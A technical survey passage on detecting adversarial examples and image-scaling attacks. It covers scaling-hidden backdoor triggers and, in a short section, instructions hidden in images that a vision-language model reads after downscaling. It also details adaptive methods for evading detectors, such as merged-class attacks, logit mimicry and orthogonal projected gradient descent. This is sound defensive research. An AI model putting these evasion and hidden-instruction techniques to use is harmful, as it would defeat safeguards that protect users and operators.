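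At a false positive rate of 1%, the histogram detector flagged 94.5% of these images and the color-scattering detector 48.2%. In the larger 2023 test, both frequency detectors stayed above 99% on 30% blends, while the median clean filter dropped from 99.8% to 93.5%. A fainter target makes the two versions of an image more alike, which weakens methods that compare them, but the peaks that the frequency detectors look for remain well above the background.

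Even these blends add recognizable content from another photograph. The attacker makes the smallest change that adds this content and does not try to disguise the peaks. The high scores show that a well-designed detector can find the trace such an attack leaves. They do not measure how well the detectors perform when an attacker tries to remove the trace, or on a joint attack, which adds no second picture.

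### Hidden backdoor triggers

A backdoor's trigger is the mark that activates it. In the version that Quiring and Rieck studied, the attacker puts a black square in the corner of some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained network behaves normally on ordinary images but gives the chosen label to any image with the square. People could notice the attack because the square is visible, unless an image-scaling attack hides it until the system shrinks the image.

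If the attacker trained the model, hiding the square in images at the time of use keeps anyone who inspects them from discovering the backdoor. If the attacker can only contribute training data, hiding the square there gets the images past a reviewer. The attacker can later show the square openly, for instance on a road sign, without any scaling attack. When Quiring and Rieck altered 5% of the training images, they gained almost complete control over how the model classified pictures with the square, and hiding it did not reduce the success rate. A close look could still reveal unusual noise in the corner, because the square contrasts strongly with its surroundings.

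Both detectors from 2019 failed on these images because the trigger was so small. In the 2023 test, it was a square covering 225 of the 50,176 pixels in the scaled image, or less than half a percent. If the square were 100 brightness levels darker than what it covered, it would add about 45 to the mean squared difference between an image and its rescaled copy. That score had a standard deviation of 218 among the harmless photographs in *Decamouflage*, so an increase of 45 is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

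Quiring and colleagues found only four detectors that did much better than chance: peak spectrum, peak distance and the two patch-based filters. Peak spectrum was the most accurate, at 89.8%, which means it flagged about 81% of the triggers. Peak distance flagged about 63%, and the patch-based filters flagged just over half. The researchers write that their spatial methods, which compare pixels, detect at least three out of four attacks, but that figure is the accuracy, not the share of attacks detected.

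Peak spectrum's results varied with the trigger's appearance. It reached 93.0% on a black circle of 305 pixels but only 78.8% on a smaller, rainbow-colored square. Tuning the detector on one kind of trigger and testing it on another changed the results by less than half a point, which is useful because a defender will rarely know what trigger to expect.

The best detector also depended on the scaling algorithm. For nearest-neighbor scaling in TensorFlow, the targeted patch-clean filter scored 86.2% and peak spectrum scored 84.8%. For bicubic scaling, the filter scored 62.0% and peak spectrum scored 93.5%. Attacks on bicubic scaling leave stronger peaks and give the filter more pixels to rebuild. A defender who knows which algorithm the system uses can choose the detector accordingly.

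### Combining detectors

The detectors use different evidence, so combining them might catch attacks that one alone would miss. But on whole-image attacks in the 2023 study, the best combination did no better than peak distance alone. The combination used four detectors and flagged an image when a majority of them did, and both it and peak distance made no errors.

To detect hidden triggers, Quiring and colleagues combined peak spectrum with the targeted patch-clean filter, flagging an image if either method did. The combination found 86.0% of the triggers, more than peak spectrum alone, but doubled the false positive rate to 2.0%. Its accuracy was 92.0%. Peak spectrum alone reached 91.8% accuracy when they loosened its threshold to a false positive rate of 1.85%, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from accepting more false alarms.

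A majority vote of the best three detectors produced no false positives but found only 69.7% of the triggers. Such a vote may suit someone screening a very large dataset, where even a 1% false positive rate means many images to check by hand. The main argument for combining detectors is that an attacker then has to evade several at once, which tests on a fixed attack cannot evaluate.

### Detectors for vision-language models

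These experiments used image classifiers. Since 2025, researchers have turned to vision-language models, where the hidden content can be a written instruction. *Chameleon* reports success rates of 87% to 91% for such an attack, in which the attacker only needs to send images and read the model's answers. It suggests checking whether an image is consistent across several scales but leaves detection to future work.

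Zhao and colleagues tested a detector based on that idea, which they call ScaleGuard. In their attack images, an image generator draws the whole scene and works the shapes of the letters into a busy texture such as foliage or woven fabric, whereas the attacks in the earlier tests altered selected pixels of an existing photograph. The instruction becomes readable when the image shrinks from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64. Since the letter shapes do not follow a pixel grid, there is no reason to expect peaks at the positions that the 2023 detectors check. Rescaling checks may also work poorly, because a harmless picture of foliage loses a lot of detail at that size too.

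Against a fixed attack, ScaleGuard reduced the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, so about four in ten of the attacks that would have worked without it still did. It rejected none of the comparable clean images. Five general-purpose changes to the input gave little protection. ScaleGuard's protection falls well short of the near-perfect figures for whole-image attacks on classifiers, though the measures differ. The threat is also narrower than the initial 61.4% suggests, because in the main experiments the attack succeeded 58.8% of the time at 64 × 64 pixels but only 17.7% at 128 × 128 and 6.9% at 224 × 224.

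All of these detectors look for content that appears when an image shrinks. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) constructs the opposite case for vision-language models, using pairs of large images that visibly differ but become identical to the last bit after scaling. The same question has different correct answers for the two images, but neither the model nor a detector that examines only the scaled image can tell them apart.

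## Tests of general adversarial-example detectors on fixed attacks

Most research on detection concerns adversarial examples in the strict sense, which exploit the classifier f and contain no hidden picture. Their changes do not follow a pixel grid, so a defender has no fixed place to look for traces of the attack. Researchers have instead looked for differences in how a classifier responds to attacks and to ordinary images. Some detectors are second classifiers trained to spot attacks, while others measure how far an image lies from the training data, how easily the prediction changes, or how well a generative model rebuilds the image.

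### The standard attacks

Many of the tests use MNIST, a set of 70,000 grayscale images of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 color images of ten kinds of object at 32 × 32 pixels.

The attacks differ in how thoroughly they search. The fast gradient method takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

J measures the classifier's error on an image x whose true label is y. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase that error, and the attack changes every pixel by the same amount, ε, in the direction that increases the error. The basic iterative method repeats this with smaller steps. DeepFool moves the image step by step toward the nearest boundary between two classes.

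The Carlini-Wagner attack solves an optimization problem for a chosen wrong label t:

minimize ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(Z* − Zₜ, −κ)

Zₜ is the classifier's raw score, or logit, for the wrong label, and Z* is the highest logit among the other labels. The constant c balances the two terms. When κ is 0, Zₜ barely exceeds Z*, and a larger κ makes the classifier more confident in the wrong label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) used this attack to re-examine ten published detectors. Six were much less effective than previously believed, even though the attack was not designed to evade them.

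### A second classifier trained on attacks

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) tested whether attacks differ from ordinary images in some regular way that a neural network can learn. They trained an image classifier as usual, froze it, and attached a small detector network. They then made an adversarial example from each training image and trained the detector to separate the originals from the attacks. The detector takes the values at one of the classifier's inner layers as input and outputs an estimated probability that the image is an attack. A middle layer worked best for most attacks, because it holds fairly abstract features at full spatial resolution.

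On CIFAR-10, the classifier was 91.3% accurate on ordinary images. The detector was more than 80% accurate on every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, although people could not see the changes to the images. On larger images from ten ImageNet classes, the detector was at least 85% accurate on every attack except a weak version of an iterative attack, where it did no better than chance. A detector trained on a stronger version of that attack was 78% accurate on the weak one, so the weak attack did leave detectable traces that the original detector had not learned to recognize.

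Carlini and Wagner rebuilt this detector and confirmed that it caught 99% of simple attacks. On their own attack, the best version they could train caught 81%, with a false positive rate of 28%. They also tested two detectors that learn directly from pixels. After training on the Carlini-Wagner attack, both caught about 98% of new adversarial examples on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, for which the detectors' inventors had made no claims, a detection rate of 70% came with a false positive rate of 40%.

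In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) train a newer detector of this family on attacks optimized to fool both it and the classifier. They tested it against adaptive attacks and report a significant improvement over ordinary training. They also observe that most current detectors are tested only against attackers who know nothing about the detector.

### Distance from the training data

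A classifier turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and images of the same class tend to have similar features. An attack on a picture of a cat may move its features into the region the classifier labels as dog, but not into the part of that region where the features of real dog pictures lie. Several detectors assume this, but they differ in how they measure an image's distance from the features of real pictures.

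Kernel density, which Feinman and colleagues proposed in 2017, averages the closeness of an image to all the training images of its predicted class t:

K(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) Σₛ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ²)

Here φ gives the features in the classifier's last hidden layer, s runs over the training images Xₜ, and σ sets how quickly closeness falls with distance. A low density suggests an attack. Carlini and Wagner found that the method worked against their attack on MNIST. But on CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples had a higher density than the images they came from, the opposite of what the method assumes.

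Two images can also have the same density but differently arranged neighbors. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measured how fast the number of neighbors grows with distance. In an m-dimensional space, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2ᵐ, so fast growth means many dimensions. They estimate the dimensionality around x from the distances r₁ to rₖ of its k nearest neighbors:

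LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ/rₖ)]⁻¹

If four neighbors lie at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimated dimension is about 1.7. If they lie at 3.4, 3.7, 3.9 and 4, the estimate is about 15, because in many dimensions most of a ball's volume is near its edge. Ordinary images should occupy a region with relatively few dimensions. An attack can change every coordinate and move an image just outside that region, where its neighbors spread out in more directions.

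The detector computes this estimate at every layer, using the 20 or 30 nearest neighbors among 100 ordinary images. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, then combines the estimates. Ma and colleagues included images with random noise as harmless examples, so that the detector would not flag every small disturbance.

The researchers report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless image. On CIFAR-10, local intrinsic dimensionality had an AUC of 98.9% for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 82.4% for the fast gradient method, compared with 91.4% and 64.9% for kernel density. The researchers used default attack settings and did not look for the strongest ones. They also tried an adaptive attack of their own, which failed.

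The 91.4% for kernel density looks inconsistent with the failure that Carlini and Wagner reported on the same dataset. But the two teams used different networks, and logistic regression can learn to flag unusually high densities as easily as low ones. Kernel density could therefore be useful even if adversarial images have higher densities than clean ones, at least for detecting the attack the regression was trained on.

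Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found that the dimensionality measure was ineffective against adversarial examples made with a network other than the target. Such transfer attacks need no access to the target model, so this is a serious weakness even when the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

A detector can also measure the distance to the average features of each class. The Mahalanobis distance counts a deviation in units of the normal variation in that direction. Suppose two features vary independently, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other of 0.5. A deviation of 10 in the first adds 1 to the squared distance, while a deviation of only 2 in the second adds 16. The score that Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use is the negative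 squared distance to the nearest class:

M(x) = max over c of −(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ here is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. The detector computes a score at each layer and gives more weight to the layers that best separate attacks from ordinary images in a validation set. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 95.8% of Carlini-Wagner attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, compared with 82.9% for local intrinsic dimensionality.

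The Mahalanobis detector did worse in a later comparison, *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy, 2023). Its accuracy on the same attack and dataset was 85.6%, while the earlier rates correspond to an accuracy of about 95.4%. One reason may be that Karkar and colleagues included attacks that had failed to fool the classifier. They also used a different network.

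Their own detector tracks how an image's features change from layer to layer. In many networks, each block adds a correction to the features, and the detector records the size and direction of every correction. If an attacked cat image starts with features near those of other cats but ends with features near those of dogs, its path must diverge from the other cats' path at some layer. The detector reached 98.0% on the Carlini-Wagner attack, and its inventors also tested it against adaptive attacks.

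Researchers still use internal features to detect adversarial images. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes a detector that learns the usual outputs of hidden neurons from natural images alone. The survey reports strong results against attackers with little or partial knowledge of the system, but these results do not cover white-box attackers. The 2026 sparse-autoencoder detector for vision-language models also uses internal features.

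### Disagreement after the input changes

An attacker usually searches for a change that fools the classifier on one exact image. Slightly altering the attacked image may therefore undo the attack, while the classifier should still label a normal photograph of a dog as a dog after the same alteration.

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, compare the classifier's prediction for an image with its prediction for a simplified copy. One way to simplify the image is to reduce the number of brightness levels. With 16 levels instead of 256, pixel values of 100 and 103 become the same, so a change of three levels disappears. The other is to smooth each pixel using its neighbors. If q is the simplifying step, the score is the difference between the two predictions:

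s(x) = ‖f(x) − f(q(x))‖

In this formula, f returns a probability for every label. Suppose f gives an attacked image of a cat 90% "dog" and 10% "cat" before smoothing, but 20% "dog" and 80% "cat" after it. The absolute differences add up to 1.4. For an unattacked image of a cat whose "cat" probability falls from 95% to 93%, the total would be only 0.04 if all the lost probability went to "dog".

Xu and colleagues combined several simplifying steps into one detector and tested it on eleven fixed attacks. At a false positive rate of about 5%, its detection rate was 98% on MNIST and 85% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports accuracy of 98.8% on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10 for the Carlini/Wagner attack alone. These results depended on the attack settings. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary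 Strength* (2018) reports that stronger settings of standard attacks readily got past the combined detector with little visible distortion.

A related method leaves the image alone and varies the network. Dropout switches off a random part of the network on each run, and the detector measures how much the predictions vary:

U(x) = average of ‖f(x)‖² − ‖average of f(x)‖²

If two runs give probabilities of (1, 0) and (0, 1), U is 0.5, and if they agree, it is 0. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that this test caught 96% of simple attacks at a false positive rate below 1%, but 75% of Carlini-Wagner attacks. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of Carlini-Wagner attacks.

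The log-odds test adds random noise to the image and examines how the logits change. Suppose a classifier labels an attacked image of a cat "dog", with logits of 12 for "dog" and 8 for "cat". With noise added, the logits average 10 and 9.5, so "cat" has gained 3.5 on "dog". If "cat" gains only 0.2 on average for unattacked images of dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.6, a gain of 3.5 is 5.5 standard deviations above the mean. The test flags the image and suggests "cat" as the right label.

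According to Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, the test's inventors reported a 99% detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. Hosseini and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with 256 noisy copies of each image. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, the detection rate was 38.2% with a noise standard deviation of 0.01 and 96.6% with a standard deviation of 0.1.

Surprisingly, noise of 10 also gave 96.9%. Noise that strong wipes out almost the entire picture, so the noisy copies contain little information about whether the image was originally a cat. The score then depends mainly on how extreme the logits were before the noise was added. The researchers had set κ to 50, which produces very confident wrong answers, so at this noise level the test may have detected unusual confidence instead of fragility. An attack with a lower κ would produce wrong answers with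 less confidence.

### Reconstruction by a generative model

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. If it has learned only from ordinary images, it should rebuild them well and have more trouble with attacks. With E for the compressing half and D for the rebuilding half, the score is

s(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖

Meng and Chen's MagNet (2017) uses autoencoders in this way. Xu and colleagues describe the same idea as a filter that leaves the classifier unchanged, since the defender can give the classifier the rebuilt image instead of the original. The autoencoder then also serves as a prevention defense.

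Reconstruction error is a weak signal of an attack when the photograph has a lot of detail. An attack may change each pixel by only a few brightness levels, and an autoencoder can easily introduce larger errors when it reconstructs harmless foliage or fur. A defender can instead compare the classifier's predictions before and after reconstruction, which is a form of disagreement test.

A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, can also rebuild the image. The defender adds noise to the input, has the model remove it, and compares the result with the input. More noise destroys more of the attack but also more of the real photograph, so the amount of noise affects both the detection rate and the false positive rate.

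### Where the detectors sit in the pipeline

Scaling-artifact detectors examine the full-size file X before the scaling step g. In the tests described here, the general detectors work on x, the smaller image that the classifier f receives, or on what f computes from it. Detectors that use pixels run between g and f. Detectors that use internal features need access to the classifier itself, which an operator who rents a model over the internet may not have. Feature squeezing needs only the model's predictions, but it requires another run of the model for every simplified copy of the image. The log-odds test required 256 runs.

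General detectors and scaling-artifact detectors can therefore each miss attacks that the other easily detects. When an image-scaling attack turns a 672 × 672 image of a sheep into a 224 × 224 image of a wolf, the smaller image is an ordinary picture of a wolf. Its features should be close to those of other wolf images, and slight smoothing should not change the prediction, so a general detector is unlikely to flag it. If an attacker submits an adversarial example that is already 224 × 224 pixels, the system does not scale it, so there are no scaling artifacts to detect.

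The same detection method can give different results before and after scaling. If the system uses nearest-neighbor scaling, a 3 × 3 median filter applied to the full-size sheep image removes the altered pixels, as the clean filter does. The classifier then outputs "wolf" without the filter and "sheep" with it, which exposes the attack. After scaling, the same filter would only smooth the wolf image slightly.

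A joint attack leaves some evidence in both the large image, where it alters pixels, and the scaled one, where it causes a small disturbance. The tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 give little indication of how well general detectors would recognize this disturbance, because their images were already the classifier's input size. These tests leave out preprocessing, which Serban and colleagues count as part of the system that a black-box attacker queries.

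### Detectors that learn one attack's habits

Most of these detectors need examples of attacks, at least to set their weights. They can detect new images from an attack used in training more easily than images from an unfamiliar attack. Karkar and colleagues measured the difference on CIFAR-10. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the accuracy after training on the attack named in that row, and the second is the accuracy after training only on the fast gradient method.

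| Attack in the test | Scene statistics | Mahalanobis distance | Path through the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 95.0% / 93.9% | 86.8% / 77.2% | 97.5% / 96.0% |
| AutoAttack, a set of several attacks | 88.8% / 51.8% | 80.5% / 72.1% | 88.9% / 85.1% |
| DeepFool | 99.8% / 51.4% | 91.5% / 80.1% | 100.0% / 91.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 93.9% / 50.8% | 85.6% / 79.9% | 98.0% / 93.2% |

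The scene-statistics detector, which checks whether pixel values follow the patterns of natural photographs, fell from 93.9% to 50.8%, close to chance, on the Carlini-Wagner attack. It still worked on the basic iterative method, a close relative of the fast gradient method. A likely reason is that both of these methods move pixels in steps of fixed size, while the Carlini-Wagner attack changes each pixel by a different amount. A detector that had learned to recognize fixed steps would miss the Carlini-Wagner changes.

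Metzen and colleagues saw a similar effect on ImageNet. A detector trained on the fast gradient method was 89% accurate on that attack but only 61% accurate on one version of DeepFool. Detectors trained on DeepFool generalized much better to the simpler attacks.

A rule learned from one attack sometimes ranks harmless and adversarial images in reverse on another. Ma and colleagues trained the dropout test on the fast gradient method and tried it on an iterative attack that always takes 50 steps. The test's AUC was 2.65%, so it almost always gave the harmless image the more suspicious score. The extra steps probably push the image so far past the boundary between classes that the network becomes more certain of its wrong answer than it normally is of a right one.

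Other measures generalize better across attacks. Local intrinsic dimensionality, also trained only on the fast gradient method, still had an AUC of 93.3% on the Carlini-Wagner attack. The detector that follows an image's path through the layers lost only 1.5 to 9 points on the attacks in the table. These results suggest that several attack programs leave a common trace. A high score on a single standard attack shows only that the detector can recognize what that program produces at those settings. Another program might fool the classifier without leaving the same trace.

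The dataset can also cause the trace. One detector that Carlini and Wagner examined uses principal component analysis, which ranks the patterns in a set of images by how much they vary. On MNIST, adversarial examples contained far more of the lowest-ranked patterns than ordinary digits did. Those patterns lie mostly in the border of the image, where an ordinary digit's pixels are almost always black and an attack makes some of them slightly brighter. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the difference disappeared on that dataset.

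## Tests in which the attacker knows the detector

An attacker who knows which trace a detector looks for can try to avoid leaving it. For example, Carlini and Wagner evaded the detector based on principal component analysis by changing only the highest-ranked components of each image, which barely affect the black border around a handwritten digit. Earlier attacks left the trace only because their objective did not penalize it.

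### A second condition for the attacker to meet

Without a detector, the attacker looks for a small change that makes the classifier f return a wrong label ŷ. A detector with score t and threshold τ adds a second condition:

minimize ‖x′ − x‖₂ subject to f(x′) = ŷ and t(x′) ≤ τ

A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values that the attacker can adjust, which leaves a lot of freedom to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. To stop every attack, the detector must flag every misclassified image near the original photograph, but a test on a fixed attack usually checks only one such image per photograph.

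Suppose an image has only two pixels, with values x₁ and x₂. A picture of a cat lies at (0, 0), and people notice any change longer than 2. The classifier labels an image "dog" when x₁ + x₂ is at least 2, so the smallest change that fools it is (1, 1), with a length of 1.41. A detector that flags any image in which x₂ is above 0.5 catches this change, but an attacker who knows this rule can use (1.5, 0.5) instead. The classifier still labels the image "dog", the detector doesn't flag it, and the change is only 12% longer.

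Suppose instead that the detector examines only images that the classifier calls "dog" and flags those in which x₁ − x₂ is below 4. It passes real pictures of dogs, which lie at points such as (4, −1). The closest point to the cat that satisfies both conditions is now (3, −1), which is 3.16 away, so no attack within the limit of 2 can succeed. Both detectors catch the fixed attack at (1, 1), so a test on that attack alone would give them the same score.

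Carlini and Wagner's main device for meeting both conditions is to treat "flagged" as one more class. One of the detectors they studied, by Grosse and colleagues, already worked this way: it was a classifier with an extra class for attacks, so they could attack it like any other classifier. When the detector is a separate network, Carlini and Wagner merge it with the classifier. If the classifier has N classes with logits Z₁ to Z_N, and the detector's raw output D(x) is positive when it flags an image, the merged function is

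G(x)ᵢ = Zᵢ(x) for i ≤ N

G(x)_{N+1} = (D(x) + 1) · max over j of Zⱼ(x)

An attacked image of a cat might have logits of 12 for "dog" and 8 for "cat". If D is 0.5, the extra class has a value of 1.5 × 12 = 18, which is the highest, so G returns "flagged". If the attacker lowers D to −0.25, that value falls to 0.75 × 12 = 9, and G returns "dog". An attack that makes G return "dog" therefore both fools the classifier and evades the detector, and the attacker can find it with an existing attack program. The multiplication keeps the extra value on the same scale as the logits, because the search would have trouble balancing the parts of the objective if one were thousands of times larger than another.

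### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner evaluated ten detectors from seven papers. Against a white-box attacker who knew the detector and its parameters, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, they could evade each detector with adversarial images that people could not tell from the originals.

The table gives the average size of the change for the detectors with published figures. A larger change means the detector made the attack harder. The sizes are comparable only within a dataset.

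| Detector | Dataset | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for attacks | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate classifier on pixels | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Separate classifier on an inner layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The first two detectors caught about 98% of fixed attacks on MNIST, but an adaptive attack succeeded every time with a change only 10% to 13% larger. Detectors that were neural networks did worst overall. Carlini and Wagner find this unsurprising, since an attack that can fool one network can plausibly fool two.

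Kernel density, which measures how close an image's features are to those of training images, required a different attack. The attack first fooled the classifier, then continued the search with a penalty for low density. The penalty fell to zero once the image was more typical of its new class than half the training images. The changes had a size of 3.81, large enough that people could begin to notice them. The attacker did not need the defender's training data, since an attack built from a separate 5% of the data worked equally well.

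The dropout detector, which flags images when random versions of a network disagree, shows how a badly designed attack can make a detector look strong. Carlini and Wagner first tried the extra-class device, and the detector still caught 60% of the attacks. They found that the detector's score was hard for the search to use because it depends on probabilities instead of logits. So they took several copies of the network, each with its random choices fixed, and looked for one change that made all of them return the same wrong label, leaving the detector no disagreement to measure. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

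Reporting only the first attempt would have made the detector seem more robust than it was. Even so, dropout made the image changes needed for an attack on CIFAR-10 about five times larger, though still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

One of the ten methods blurred each image with a 3 × 3 average before classifying it. Against an attack that did not account for the blur, this restored the right label for 80% of the adversarial examples that had only just fooled the classifier. But the average is simple arithmetic, so an attacker can include it in the search by attacking f(blur(x)) instead of f(x). Attacks that did this needed no larger a change to the image than attacks on the classifier without the blur.

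An attacker who knows how to train a similar detector doesn't always need the original's parameters. To test this, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one protected model on each half and attacked the second using only the first. For the extra-class detector, 98% of the attacks also worked on the second model, the same share as for unprotected models, and the changes to the images were 4% larger.

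### Retraining the log-odds detector

A defender might respond by training the detector on the adaptive attacks. In 2019, Hosseini and colleagues tried this with the log-odds test, which flags an image if random noise raises another label's score relative to that of the predicted label.

The obvious adaptive attack is to look for an adversarial image that keeps its wrong label when noise is added. This attack cut the test's detection rate from 99.9% to 48.8%, at a false positive rate of 5% and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. A small neural network that Hosseini and colleagues trained on the same logits still caught 93.5% of the adversarial images, because their logits remained unusual in other ways.

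Their second attack copies the logits of harmless images. For each class, the attacker averages the logits of ordinary images in that class, once without noise (h) and once with it (h′). The attacker then searches for an image x′ that minimizes

α‖Z(x′) − h‖ + (1 − α)‖Z(x′ + δ) − h′‖

where δ is random noise and α, set to 0.25, balances the two parts. To fool the classifier into answering "dog", the attacker makes the cat picture produce the logits of an average dog picture, with and without noise. The original test then caught at most 2.2% of attacks and the neural network at most 1.6%, at the same false positive rate.

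Training the network on these mimicry attacks raised its detection rate on new ones to 62.7%. When the researchers added the retrained detector's output to the attack's objective, the rate dropped to 1.7%. They then attacked and retrained the detector in each of 25 rounds, using 1,000 new attacks and 1,000 harmless images per round. The final detector caught 83.1% of the older mimicry attacks but only 2.9% of new attacks aimed at it. Its threshold was set at a false positive rate of 5%, so it flagged harmless images more often than these new attacks.

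In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues independently broke the same test and explained why the obvious attack had failed. The test's score is the classifier's original margin of confidence plus the amount by which a rival label leads after noise is added. In the example of the attacked cat, noise changes the logits from 12 for "dog" and 8 for "cat" to 10 and 9.5, so the original margin is 12 − 8 = 4, the rival's lead is 9.5 − 10 = −0.5, and the score is 3.5.

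Attacks that minimize the change to an image stop close to the boundary between classes, where noise easily changes the label, so the second part is large. Attacks that maximize confidence in the wrong label make the first part large. Making the label robust to noise reduces only the second part. The classifier labels an ordinary picture of a dog with moderate confidence, and that label is moderately robust to noise, so an attack that copies the picture's logits keeps both parts in the normal range. When Tramèr and colleagues did this with the logits of a single real image, the test caught 17% of attacks. After they also averaged the attack's objective over random noise, it caught none.

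Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the statistics of logits cannot reveal adversarial examples, a broad conclusion from one classifier, one dataset and a detector with two small hidden layers. Tramèr and colleagues point out that matching another image's logits is much harder when the classifier has been trained on attacked images with their correct labels, which is called adversarial training. They leave open how well the log-odds test would work with such a classifier.

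### Thirteen defenses that had passed adaptive tests

Hardly any of the defenses published up to 2017 had been tested against an adaptive attack, but by 2020 nearly all new ones had been, at least by their inventors. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences, some of them detectors and others classifiers designed to resist attack, and circumvented them all. The inventors of twelve confirmed that the new evaluations were accurate, and the remaining team did not reply.

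Hu and colleagues designed a detector to catch both kinds of attack that the log-odds test confuses. It flags an image if noise changes the prediction too much, which catches images close to a boundary. It also attacks the image and flags it if changing the label takes too many steps, which catches images far from a boundary. Hu and colleagues tested the detector with an adaptive attack that combined four objectives in a single formula, but Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could minimize all four at once.

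Their replacement is much simpler. It makes an adversarial example x′ in which the classifier is very confident and then blends it with the original image x:

x_α = αx′ + (1 − α)x

At α = 1 the image is too far from the boundary, and at α = 0 it is the original. The attacker tries a value in the middle, sees which of the two checks fails, and halves the remaining range until both pass. This search reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 with no detections, and to below 1% on ImageNet.

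Several of the inventors' attacks had a more basic flaw, which was that improving the objective did not necessarily improve the attack. One defense had a separate detector for each class and used only the detector for the predicted class, but the inventors' attack tried to satisfy the detectors for all the wrong classes. If the classifier now labels an attacked image of a cat as a dog, only the dog detector matters, and trying to satisfy the ship detector too wastes part of the small change that the attacker can make.

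Randomness caused similar errors. ME-Net, a prevention defense, discards random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Its developers ran their attack several times with different random choices, but each step of the search still followed a noisy direction. The model stayed 35% accurate under this attack, but only 15% accurate when each step was averaged over 40 random choices. For a version with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% under the first attack to 32% under the second. This is worse than adversarial training without ME-Net, which gives more than 40%, probably because the developers had trained the model on the weaker attack.

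Tramèr and colleagues found that existing techniques were enough to break these defenses. The hard part was adapting the techniques to each defense, which they argue no automatic tool can do reliably. AutoAttack, a widely used set of standard attacks, cannot be applied directly to many detectors because it has no objective for evading them. The result of an adaptive test therefore depends on the testers' skill and effort, and a defense's inventors may stop looking for better attacks once their own fail.

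### When the two conditions pull in different directions

An attack can also fail because a change that helps meet one condition works against the other. In the first toy example, the fixed attack at (1, 1) fools the classifier but triggers the detector. The quickest way to lower the detector's score is to reduce x₂, in the direction (0, −1). But this also reduces x₁ + x₂, so the label switches back to "cat". A search that corrects one failure at a time may alternate between the two, even though (1.5, 0.5) satisfies both conditions.

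Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) proposed a remedy in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. It removes from each step the part that would undo progress on the other condition. Here, the direction that matters to the classifier is (1, 1). Subtracting the part of (0, −1) that lies along it gives

(0, −1) + ½(1, 1) = (½, −½)

A step of this size from (1, 1) leads to (1.5, 0.5). The step lowers the detector's score without changing x₁ + x₂, so the classifier still outputs "dog". In a real network the boundaries curve, so the attack needs many small steps and must recalculate the directions each time. Bryniarski and colleagues report that, against four recent detectors, their method cut the classifiers' accuracy to 0% with no detections.

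The method fails when no change within the permitted limit satisfies both conditions. For the second toy detector, the same procedure moves from (1, 1) toward (3, −1) but reaches the limit of 2 before it gets there. A failed attack is good evidence for a detector only if the testers can show that the attack failed because no solution exists within the limit, and not because the search stalled.

### Detectors that kept some protection

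The detector that follows an image's path through the layers of a network did better in its inventors' tests. In 2023, Karkar and colleagues ran two adaptive attacks on it, both with white-box access to the classifier. In the first, the attacker learned only whether the detector had flagged an image. In the second, the attacker knew which features the detector used. The first attack turned 6.8% of detected adversarial examples into undetected ones that still fooled the classifier, and the second did so for 14%. Since the detector had caught almost all successful attacks before, they estimated its worst-case detection rate at 85%.

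The first attack succeeded against the Mahalanobis detector 12.9% of the time, so the newer detector did improve on an older one under the same conditions. However, "worst case" means the worse of two attacks, neither of which had complete knowledge of the newer detector. That detector's final stage is a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose output changes in jumps, so a gradient-based search has no useful gradient to follow. Tramèr and colleagues repeatedly found that such obstacles slow attackers down but do not eliminate the images that evade detection.

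The features, which are the size and direction of each block's correction, respond smoothly to the pixels, so an attacker could try to match them to the features of a real image, as the successful attacks on the log-odds test matched logits. A stronger test would give the attacker the trained forest and let them try several ways of steering these features. Without such a test, the 85% figure describes the detector's performance only against attackers with limited knowledge.

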